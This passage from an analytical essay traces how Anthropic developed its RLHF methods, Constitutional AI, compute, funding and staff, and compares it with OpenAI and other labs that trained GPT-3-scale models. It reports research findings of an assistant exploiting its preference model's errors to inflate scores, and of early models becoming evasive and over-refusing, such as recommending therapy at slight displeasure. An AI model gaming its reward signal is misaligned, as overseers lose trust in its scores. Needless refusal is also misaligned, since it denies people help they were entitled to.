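The team then studied when it is worth training a model on preferences and not just to imitate good examples. Preference models were much better than imitation models at picking out the better answer on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarizing, and the gap tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests.

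Human comparisons are expensive, so the team also looked for free ones. Before training preference models on specialised data, they trained them on millions of pairs from public websites, including answers from Stack Exchange, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. This extra stage, called preference-model pretraining, helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from as few as 500 specialised comparisons, even when the subject had little to do with the websites.

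The extra stage worked better when the researchers simply labelled the public examples as good or bad than when they kept the rankings, which surprised some of them. With 500 specialised comparisons, the difference in accuracy was about 5 percentage points. They thought this was because a model that has learned one detailed ranking must unlearn it before learning another, and an experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

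None of this required reinforcement learning, but the prompt and the preference models became parts of the RLHF system that Anthropic described four months later. Within a year of leaving OpenAI, the founders were adding to the method with their new colleagues.

### Crowdworkers and weekly retraining

To train the April 2022 assistant, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with its models and choose between two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to get the model to say something harmful, such as how to rob a bank, and picked the more harmful reply.

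The team collected comparisons in three rounds. The first used the context-distilled model and produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. In the second, the model usually wrote 16 replies for each one it showed, and an early preference model chose the best. This round added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 for harm. The third round ran for about five weeks. Crowdworkers talked to models trained with RLHF, and the team retrained both the preference models and the assistants roughly once a week. This round added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness.

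Weekly retraining addresses a problem the OpenAI researchers had already encountered. As an assistant improves, its answers become better than most of those the preference model has seen, so the model's scores become less reliable. Fresh comparisons of the better answers help correct this. Because later rounds also enlarged the dataset, Bai and colleagues controlled for size by training assistants on two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the first round, and the other was an even mix of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mix.

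This schedule was close to the batches Ziegler and colleagues had recommended in 2019, but Anthropic managed labelers differently than OpenAI had. It selected its main crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by the quality of their choices. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, but the team hoped variety would make up for the noise. The assistant improved anyway, so close supervision of labelers may matter less than the work on summaries suggested, at least for conversation.

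The most striking pattern came from reinforcement learning itself. For much of training, the gain in preference-model score grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

gain in score ∝ √KL

Suppose training has moved the model a small distance ε from its starting point. Nobody had trained the starting model to score well, so moving in a good direction raises the score in proportion to ε. KL divergence is zero at the starting point and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, and near it KL grows with ε². The improvement in score therefore grows with √KL, which means that doubling it takes four times the divergence.

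Bai and colleagues noted that the earlier results on summaries fit a similar pattern. They suggested that developers might use the line to predict a large model's performance after RLHF by combining a small model's training curve with the large model's initial score. This applied to RLHF the way of thinking that Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had brought from pretraining.

The team also tested how far they could trust the scores. They split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the assistant higher than the other did, a sign that the assistant was exploiting that model's mistakes. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

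Anthropic's penalty was very weak, with β set to 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1, and the team suspected it was unnecessary. The assistant must have stayed near its starting point mostly because of the length of training and the quality of the preference model.

Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The assistant once told a researcher that five is greater than seven. When the researcher objected, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

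### InstructGPT and the same ancestry

OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper a month before Anthropic's paper. Both teams used human comparisons, a preference model and PPO, but made different choices about almost everything else.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Before reinforcement learning | Imitation of answers that people had written | Context distillation |
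| Main source of prompts | Users of OpenAI's models | Crowdworkers and a language model |
| People comparing answers | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test | Crowdworkers, chosen mainly for their writing |
| Answers per comparison | 4 to 9, ranked | 2 |
| Preference model | 6 billion parameters | Up to 52 billion parameters |
| Harmful requests in training | Helpfulness took priority | Separate comparisons about harm |

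Some of these choices depended on whether the company had a product. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, so it could collect real requests from people trying its early instruction-following models. Anthropic had no product, so it had to pay people to invent conversations. Ranking several answers also used labelers' time efficiently, because a ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

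The choice of preference model size is harder to explain by resources. Ouyang and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training was sometimes unstable at 175 billion. Anthropic trained preference models as large as its assistant. Its largest models were smaller than 175 billion parameters, but the choice is at least consistent with Anthropic's strength in training large models making up for its inexperience in reinforcement learning.

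Both methods worked. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The two teams got different results on other skills. OpenAI found that RLHF made its models worse at some standard language tests, and mixed pretraining text back into the training to limit the damage. At Anthropic, only the smaller models got worse. Its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most tests when the prompt included no examples, even though Anthropic hadn't mixed in pretraining text.

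No common test covers both assistants, so these results can't show which team was better at RLHF. But Anthropic published a working system about a month after OpenAI, which had kept most of the specialists, so the missing experience probably didn't delay Anthropic by years.

OpenAI was also learning from Anthropic by this time. Ouyang and colleagues took their criteria for a good assistant (helpful, honest and harmless) from Anthropic's 2021 paper.

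### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's method of collecting data about harm unexpectedly let models score well by refusing to answer. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the comparisons contained many examples of what to avoid but very few of how to respond well to a harmful request. Some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team wanted an assistant more like a hostage negotiator, which would explain its objections and try to talk the person out of a harmful request. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests only partly solved the problem.

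*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described another solution, which replaced human judgements about harm with a model's own. People supplied a few worked examples and about ten written principles, which the team called a constitution. Anthropic later used the method to train Claude.

Training has two stages. The first starts with an assistant that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The developers give it a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and it suggests an app. They then ask it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and it points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against breaking in. The developers can repeat the criticism and rewriting several times with different principles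 before fine-tuning a pretrained model on the final answers.

In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model compares them against one of the principles and chooses the answer that fits it better. These choices replace the crowdworkers' comparisons about harm. The developers add human comparisons about helpfulness, train a preference model on the mixture, and run reinforcement learning as before.

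Before relying on a model's judgement, Bai and colleagues tested it on 438 pairs of answers, about half of them new and deliberately difficult. Accuracy rose with model size, and rose further for the larger models when they reasoned step by step before choosing. At 52 billion parameters, the models were approaching the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. The method would probably have worked much worse with small models, so it depended on Anthropic's ability to train large ones.

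Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and evasiveness was the fault the team had set out to fix. Still, the new assistants had learned to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness.

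Changing the assistant's behaviour also became faster. With ordinary RLHF, a company that wants the assistant to handle some kind of request differently has to collect new human comparisons. With a constitution, it can rewrite a sentence and have a model produce the labels again. The principles are also short enough for outsiders to read, unlike 100,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

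Constitutional AI is the best evidence in this area that Anthropic was producing its own know-how. It grew out of a mistake the company made in its own data collection, more than a year after the founders left OpenAI. The first three authors, Yuntao Bai, Saurav Kadavath and Sandipan Kundu, had worked on neither GPT-3 nor the earlier preference papers.

However, the method still uses parts of the earlier approach, starting from an RLHF model and ending with a preference model and reinforcement learning. The broader ambition of using AI to help people supervise AI also goes back to OpenAI, where Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei published a proposal along those lines in 2018. Stiennon and colleagues named it as a future direction for their own work two years later. But OpenAI's papers did not contain a tested procedure for doing it with a written set of principles and a general-purpose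 assistant.

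## Claude's timeline set against compute, money and staff

When Anthropic published its Constitutional AI paper in December 2022, it had raised over $700 million but had not released a product. By the time it released Claude 3 Opus fifteen months later, it had far more computing power, money and staff.

### From the founding to Claude 3 Opus

| Date | Model or milestone | Training compute (FLOP) | Capital raised so far | Staff |
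| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2021 | Founding | – | Unknown | Seven founders and a few others |
| May 2021 | First funding round | – | $124 million | At least 11 from OpenAI |
| December 2021 | 52-billion-parameter model | 1.25 × 10^23 | $124 million | Unknown |
| April 2022 | Second funding round | – | $704 million | About 40 |
| Summer 2022 | Working chatbot, not yet public | Unknown | $704 million | About 50 |
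| March 2023 | Claude | Unknown | About $1 billion | Unknown |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24, give or take a factor of 30 | About $1.45 billion | Passing 100 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25, give or take a factor of 5 | At least $2.7 billion | Unknown |

The early funding figures come from Anthropic, which announced a first round of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021) and, in April 2022, another $580 million and a team of "around 40 people". The staff figure of 50 for that summer comes from *Anthropic*, a profile in the Indian magazine *Open* (Singh, 2026). The later funding totals add about $300 million that Google reportedly invested, a $450 million round in May 2023 and the first $1.25 billion from Amazon that September. They leave out several billion dollars that Amazon and Google had promised but not yet paid.

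On these figures, the compute behind Anthropic's largest model grew about 130-fold in 27 months, while OpenAI's grew about 67-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic started with less compute and ended roughly level with OpenAI. Much of its progress after 2021 therefore came with this increase in compute.

### How far to trust the compute estimates

The compute figure for the 2021 model is fairly reliable because it follows from the model's published size and amount of training text. Anthropic has not published those numbers for Claude 3 Opus, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated its compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to models with known compute and scores, and read off the compute that would match Opus's score. It then took the median across the tests.

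To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on what it could find out about the hardware and the length of training. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table with the same estimate, gives a 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The gap between Opus and GPT-4 is therefore well within the margin of error.

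The estimate for Claude 2 is much less certain. *Compute-intensive models* labels it "speculative", which Epoch AI defines as accurate to within a factor of 30 either way. Claude 2 could have used anywhere from about as much compute as the 2021 model to seven times the estimate for Opus.

A more basic problem with using the Opus figure to study know-how is that Epoch AI estimated the compute from test scores. It assumed that Anthropic turned compute into scores about as well as the companies in the comparison group, but that is part of what such a study would need to find out. If experience had let Anthropic match GPT-4 with half the usual compute, Opus would have had the same scores, and Epoch AI's method would still have produced the usual estimate. Epoch AI adds that Opus's compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's, but does not give its evidence.

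### How far behind OpenAI Anthropic was

The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. Anthropic's paper on its 52-billion-parameter model came out about 18 months later, in December 2021, when the company was less than a year old.

Anthropic's model used only about 40% of GPT-3's compute, but it was probably close to GPT-3 in quality because it trained on more text. The formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper predicts a loss within about 0.02 of GPT-3's. This comparison is rough because the two companies used different training text and the formula was fitted to DeepMind's models, but it makes December 2021 a reasonable date for Anthropic publicly catching up with GPT-3.

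In an online discussion about the spread of GPT-3's technology, one commenter guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally after about six months, which would be mid-2021. The commenter's only stated reason was that Anthropic had the people who made GPT-3. The guess is plausible, since the December paper describes many experiments on the finished models, and a thousand A100 chips could have trained the largest one in under two weeks. But Anthropic has not published a date that would confirm it.

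OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Anthropic's lag, measured by release dates, had fallen from about 18 months to just under 12.

Release dates also depend on how long each company keeps a finished model to itself. OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4 says that the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Anthropic has given no such date for Opus, but its training data included text from the internet as of August 2023, so training presumably ended between then and the following March. The two lags are related by

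lag in training = lag in release + OpenAI's wait − Anthropic's wait

If Anthropic also waited seven months, the lag in training was about 12 months. If it waited only one or two months, the lag was 17 or 18 months, and Anthropic had not gained on OpenAI since 2021. The comparison with 2021 assumes the two companies had waited about equally long before publishing their earlier models, which outsiders can't check.

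Although Anthropic seems to have been catching up with a richer rival when models are compared by release date, it may only have been keeping pace, judging by when they were trained. If so, less of its progress has to be explained by know-how. Keeping pace was still difficult for a company that had started from nothing, but Anthropic could have done it without being better than OpenAI at training models.

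The choice of dates matters even more for chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic introduced Claude three to four months later, in March 2023. A few partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had already been testing Claude for months. The general public waited longer, because Anthropic did not open its own chat website until it released Claude 2 in July.

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That does not prove Anthropic was ahead, because OpenAI may have had a similar chatbot in-house. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI said the underlying model had finished training in early 2022. The two companies were probably much closer in their ability to build a chatbot than their release dates suggest.

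According to Singh, some employees feared that a successful release would push other labs to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei shared enough of this concern to hold Claude back, and later told *Time*, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." Tom Brown's explanation is that Anthropic lacked the systems to serve many users, which is less flattering to the company and therefore perhaps easier to believe. Both reasons could have played a part. Either way, several months of the delay had little to do with whether Anthropic knew how to train the model.

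### When inherited know-how mattered most

In 2021, chip time for a single training run was cheap compared with the money Anthropic had raised. Training the 52-billion-parameter model on A100s would have cost about $420,000, or about a third of 1% of the first funding round, assuming 40% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour. Smaller models, experiments and failed runs would have added to that.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Claude 3 Opus would have cost about $53 million to train at the same price and utilisation. Anthropic's first funding round would have paid for that about twice, with little left over for salaries or experiments. Training would have taken about four years on a thousand A100s, or five months on ten thousand. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview by the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei put the cost of the most expensive models of the time at $100 million,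 give or take a factor of two. Training a model of that size would not have been a sensible project for Anthropic in 2021, however experienced its staff were.

The founders' experience probably mattered most before 2023, especially in the first year, when they were repeating familiar work with a small staff. A newcomer with $124 million could have bought enough chips but would have had trouble hiring people who had trained a model as large as GPT-3.

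Training Opus took about 50 times as much compute as training GPT-3, on newer chips and at a scale none of the founders had reached at OpenAI. The founders had left long before GPT-4 finished training, so they could not have seen most of that project's problems. By 2023, Anthropic's engineers had spent two years learning from their own mistakes.

A good counterargument is that skill is worth more when training runs are expensive. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would have saved about $420,000 on the 2021 model, but about $53 million on Opus. By then, however, less of that skill came from OpenAI. The specialists who had tuned OpenAI's clusters had not moved to Anthropic, and the people who built Anthropic's training system had learned much of what they knew on the job.

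By April 2022 Anthropic had raised over $17 million for each of its roughly 40 employees. It had less money and fewer people than Google or OpenAI, but was not short of either by the standards of almost any other start-up or university laboratory. The best evidence for inherited know-how is therefore the work Anthropic published in 2021, before most of this money arrived.

### Where the staff came from

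People from OpenAI were a large part of the early team, though exactly how large is unclear. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine others, while Brown remembered about 25 people joining from OpenAI within a few months.

If nobody had left by April 2022 and no more people had joined from OpenAI, these counts suggest that roughly 15 to 29 of the company's 40 employees came from elsewhere. By that summer, at least half of the 50 employees did, and at least three-quarters would have once the company reached 100 people. Later arrivals from OpenAI would lower these shares, but it is fairly clear that most of the people at Anthropic when it released Claude 2 had not taken part in the original move.

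Many of the newcomers had little experience in AI. Midha said in the 2023 interview that four of Anthropic's seven founders had backgrounds in physics, and Amodei said the company had since hired more physicists. He argued that biology takes years to learn, while AI was so young and changed so quickly that a talented generalist could often do better than someone with long experience in the field, and that "having a lot of prior knowledge can be a disadvantage". He said Anthropic had statistics showing that these hires worked out, but did not give them.

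If a good physicist could become useful within months, a competitor could have hired physicists too, which weakens the case that know-how was Anthropic's main advantage. But Anthropic's physicists learned the work next to people who had trained GPT-3. Midha recalled that Amodei's original plan was to put enough physicists and "a few infrastructure engineers" in the same room. A company with only the physicists would have had to learn the engineering some other way. Amodei also had a reason to play down the importance of experience, since he was trying to recruit people who lacked it.

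Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic could therefore recruit people who wanted to work on its goals, as well as people who wanted to work with the team behind GPT-3. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 employees.

Anthropic also kept hiring from its competitors. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the other way round, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

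SignalFire did not publish the number of moves behind these ratios or say whether it had adjusted them for the size of each company. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and 2% of each company's engineers left for the other, four people would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. SignalFire says some of the flow from DeepMind is to be expected because DeepMind has a larger and longer-serving team.

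SignalFire's data come from self-written LinkedIn profiles, and its retention analysis covers 2023 and 2024. The data can't show how Anthropic built its first team, but they suggest another way know-how could have reached the company. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2023 might have learned things there that the founders, who had left more than two years earlier, did not know. Anthropic also hired senior engineers and researchers from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe. Some of the skill behind Claude 3 Opus may therefore have come from later hires from OpenAI, and some from companies with no connection to GPT-3.

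### How the founders' record helped raise money

Know-how, money and staff are also hard to separate because the founders' past work helped them raise money and hire staff. In the 2023 interview, Midha recalls that Amodei and Brown phoned him about three years earlier to say they were thinking of starting Anthropic. When he asked what they needed to get going, Amodei said they could get by with about $500, meaning $500 million. Midha thought he meant $500,000 and said he could probably find that somewhere, until Amodei corrected him.

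The story may have been exaggerated in retelling, and Midha has since invested in the company. But few people could ask for $500 million before starting a company and expect to be taken seriously. The first round raised only about a quarter of that, and the second brought the total well above $500 million.

Investors in the first round had little to judge except the team's past. Anthropic's announcement in May 2021 listed research that its members had done before, including GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences, but mentioned no models that Anthropic had trained. The founders had learned how to train large models through that earlier research, which also persuaded investors to fund new ones.

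Their reputation did not make fundraising easy. In Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a podcast interview from 2026, Midha recalled that many investors had turned Anthropic down, some of them because they had already backed OpenAI. He said that the company "had to do so much more with so much less", and thought this scarcity had helped by forcing it to decide what mattered most. He added that several newer AI laboratories had all the money and chips they needed but still could not produce leading models, which he blamed on their culture. As an investor in Anthropic, Midha would naturally see its early hardship in a good light.

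Anthropic's early investors may have been paying for its focus on safety as much as for its skill. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI, led the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, led the second round while he ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. An equally experienced team without connections to such funders might have raised much less in 2021 and 2022.

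By 2023, investors could also judge Anthropic by Claude. Early funding had paid for chips and salaries, which helped Anthropic build models good enough to attract investment from Amazon and Google, and that money paid for more chips. The founders' record and the early models probably drew recruits too, although there is less direct evidence for this. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success in hiring mainly to the independence it gives researchers, its flexible working arrangements and Claude's popularity among developers.

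It is misleading to treat compute and know-how as completely separate causes, because know-how can help a company raise money for compute. If two companies had the same number of chips, but one had raised the money for them because of its founders' work on GPT-3, a comparison at equal compute would show how well each company used its chips but miss that benefit. It would also be wrong to attribute all of the compute to know-how, because investors were also paying for a reputation, a set of beliefs about safety and a chance to profit from AI.

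Anthropic was also lucky with its timing. FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after Bankman-Fried led the $580 million round. If the founders had tried to raise that money at the end of 2022, they would have had to find another lead investor.

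## Other teams that matched GPT-3 or GPT-4, with and without veterans

Other organisations also trained models on the scale of GPT-3, and later of GPT-4, mostly without the people who had built those two models. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much know-how from OpenAI helped Anthropic, though nobody can know how Anthropic's first three years would have gone without the people who brought it.

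### The teams that followed GPT-3

Ben Cottier made the most detailed study of how other teams caught up with GPT-3. He spent about 500 hours on Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he finished in December 2022, and consulted about 30 people, over half of whom had worked on large language models. He looked for models that took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute, and found 13 by September 2022, including GPT-3 itself. The list leaves out Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, although the usual formula puts it just over the threshold. Some of the others were:

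| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021, a year after training |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |
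| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 billion | July 2022 |

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for most teams was getting enough compute, followed by finding people with the right machine learning and engineering skills. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project. But salaries understate the difficulty of hiring, because a team may be unable to find the right people at any normal wage.

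EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to replicate GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips. A cloud company lent them some for free, but only enough to train a 20-billion-parameter model. They ran them at 38% of peak speed, well above the 21% that Latent Space gives for GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was overconfident but still put the chance above 20%.

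Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they didn't do so sooner because they hadn't realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with scale. DeepMind realised this before Google did, and finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up its language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both laboratories by six months, though he considers anything from one to 18 months plausible.

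Believing in scaling early therefore gave Anthropic's founders little lasting advantage over well-funded labs, whose researchers could read the GPT-3 paper and change their minds.

AI21 Labs is probably the closest comparison to Anthropic. It was a start-up with none of GPT-3's authors, and it had reportedly raised only $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model slightly larger than GPT-3. Anthropic had raised $124 million by then, and published a much smaller model four months later. AI21 had a head start, since it was founded in 2017, and Anthropic may have chosen a smaller model for experiments. But AI21's success makes it hard to argue that a start-up needed GPT-3 veterans to reach GPT-3's scale.

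Some well-funded teams did worse. A Chinese group that included Huawei and Peking University built PanGu-α, a model with 207 billion parameters, but trained it with only about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. He could not tell whether the group had run out of time or money or had met a technical problem it couldn't fix.

### How much money could replace skill

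Cottier also made a simple model of how far a bigger budget can make up for a less skilled team. The cost of a project is roughly

budget = K × D × (cost of the final run at list price and full speed) / U

where U is utilisation, D is the share of the list price that the team pays for its chips, and K is the total compute divided by the compute for the final run. A K of 2 means that experiments and failed runs use as much compute as the final run. At Google's 2022 rental price for A100 chips, GPT-3's training would cost about $820,000 at list price and full speed. A team therefore needs

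U / (K × D) ≥ $820,000 / budget

With a budget of $1 million, the left side has to reach 0.82. A team could barely reach that with 50% utilisation, a K of 2 and chips at 30% of list price, which Cottier thought only the top laboratories could achieve. With $10 million, the left side only has to reach 0.082, which a team could do with 30% utilisation, a K of 5 and chips at 63% of list price, an ordinary discount. Cottier thought about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do this.

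On these figures, an extra $9 million, about 7% of Anthropic's first funding round, could make up for most of the difference between an elite team and a competent one.

This calculation probably understates the value of Anthropic's experience, because it covers only one model and leaves out time, and a less skilled team would have taken longer. On the other hand, some of the elite team's advantage comes from owning its chips, and Anthropic didn't own its chips. Cottier admits the calculation is crude, and was only 70% confident that its conclusions are roughly right. But it suggests that, at GPT-3's scale, Anthropic could have made up for a lot of inexperience by spending more money.

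### OPT-175B

OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Cottier estimated what the two projects took:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The GPT-3 costs are very uncertain. Cottier's 90% range for the final run is $5 million to $33 million, so Nicholas Joseph's figure of about $5 million is at the bottom of that range.

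Much of the sevenfold fall in cost came from better hardware. Cottier estimated that an A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used, at a similar rental price. Meta's team also had the GPT-3 paper and free software from Nvidia. Cottier guessed that publishing all of a model's training settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. He thought the lack of ready-made training code had delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by two months.

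Meta also released a 114-page logbook, in which the engineers on call recorded what went wrong. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook, the team wasted some early runs because of a bug in the code for splitting layers across chips. The team later abandoned a full-scale run and started again with different settings. Leaving the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour.

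The final run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures on the cluster of 992 A100s forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swap out over 100 machines. It estimates that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts. In total, the run restarted about every 14 hours. If each chip had failed once in five years, a cluster of this size would have stopped only every 44 hours.

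*OPT-175B*, a technical reference page, estimates that the cluster was training for only 52–59% of the two months. At $2,500 an hour, the lost time cost $1.4–1.8 million, about what Cottier estimates the whole final run cost.

The loss also kept diverging, meaning it rose without coming back down. Each time, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They noticed that when the loss diverged, the outputs of the final layer tended to jump, and the multiplier that stops tiny gradients from rounding to zero tended to collapse. So they restarted from checkpoints where the multiplier was still at least 1 and the outputs would soon start shrinking. They also lowered the limit on the gradient's size from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they tried a simpler method than Adam for updating the parameters, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back.

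Meta's team might have avoided some of this trouble with a lower learning rate. Brown and colleagues had published a peak rate of 0.00006 for GPT-3. The team chose twice that, 0.00012, and then had to lower it repeatedly. The two models differed in other ways, so the learning rate may not have been the main cause, but a GPT-3 veteran would probably have questioned the choice.

When the cluster was working, Zhang and colleagues reached 147 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 47% of the peak. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* puts this speed at about 17% above Nvidia's published figure. The figure of 147 trillion probably includes some calculations that the software repeated to save memory. Even so, Meta's team seems to have mastered speed, which engineers can test in minutes, much more easily than the problems that appear weeks into a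 run.

The team had some relevant experience. Susan Zhang, one of the lead authors, had worked at OpenAI on the system that learned to play Dota 2, though not on GPT-3.

How well OPT-175B matched GPT-3 is disputed. Zhang and colleagues used 16 tests to compare them. With no examples in the prompt, OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 on 10 tests and worse on three, and the results on the other three were hard to interpret. It fell somewhat further behind when the prompt included examples. Cottier calculated that it was about 2% less accurate on average, just close enough to count as a replication under his rules. Readers then told him that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3. Cottier replied that he probably wouldn't call it a success if he were starting again.

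### BLOOM

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face organised with academics and volunteers. The collaboration trained it between March and July 2022 on 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer.

The final run went much more smoothly than Meta's. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project's report, one or two chips failed each week, or roughly one failure per chip every five years, and spare machines took over automatically. A software bug and a lack of disk space stopped training for 5 to 10 hours at a time. The loss spiked only once, and the model quickly recovered. The fastest set-up ran at half the chips' peak speed.

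But BigScience had already failed once. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes several months spent on a 104-billion-parameter model whose loss kept diverging. The engineers blamed the FP16 number format, which cannot represent anything above about 65,500, so even 260 × 260 is too large. For BLOOM they switched to BF16, which is less precise but covers a vastly larger range. The A100s supported BF16, unlike the V100s they had used for the failed model.

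OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s, at low precision and without BF16, and GPT-3 was much larger than the model BigScience had failed to train. So its makers almost certainly knew ways to keep such a run stable that their paper did not explain. That knowledge could have saved BigScience months of work.

However, this knowledge soon became much less useful, because a team with A100s could avoid most of the problem by changing the format. These chips were already on sale in 2021, when Anthropic was building its first large models, so it may hardly have needed this knowledge.

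BigScience also had help from engineers at Microsoft, who spent many weeks on the project's needs, and at Nvidia, who answered many questions. Both teams had worked on Megatron-Turing NLG, and both advised against FP16. Hugging Face complains that people rarely discuss the "hidden knowledge" behind large models. BigScience seems to have acquired that knowledge much as Harry Collins's laser builders did, from people who had already succeeded, but by 2022 the project didn't need to ask anyone from OpenAI.

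Rewon Child, who had helped develop an early way of splitting GPT-3 across chips, co-authored the Megatron-Turing NLG paper and later Google's PaLM paper. This indirect link to GPT-3 makes it difficult to call any of these models a pure test of what people could do without veterans.

### The models on the same tests

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same tests under the same conditions. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was among the top three for accuracy, ahead of OPT-175B and BLOOM, which were more than three times its size. BLOOM was roughly level with the original GPT-3 in English, even though it was trained on dozens of languages.

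Liang and colleagues point to instruction training as a possible explanation for this result, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's know-how than it looks. Anthropic's model and the most accurate model, from OpenAI, had both been trained further to follow instructions, while OPT-175B and BLOOM had not. Anthropic's model had also seen more text per parameter. Testing whether Anthropic was better at pretraining would require comparing models trained with the same compute and data, before any instruction training.

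### The race to match GPT-4

Several companies younger than Anthropic also built models close to GPT-4. Inflection, Mistral and xAI had founders from the largest AI laboratories, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, mostly did not hire from those laboratories.

| | Inflection | Mistral | xAI | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | March 2022 | April 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
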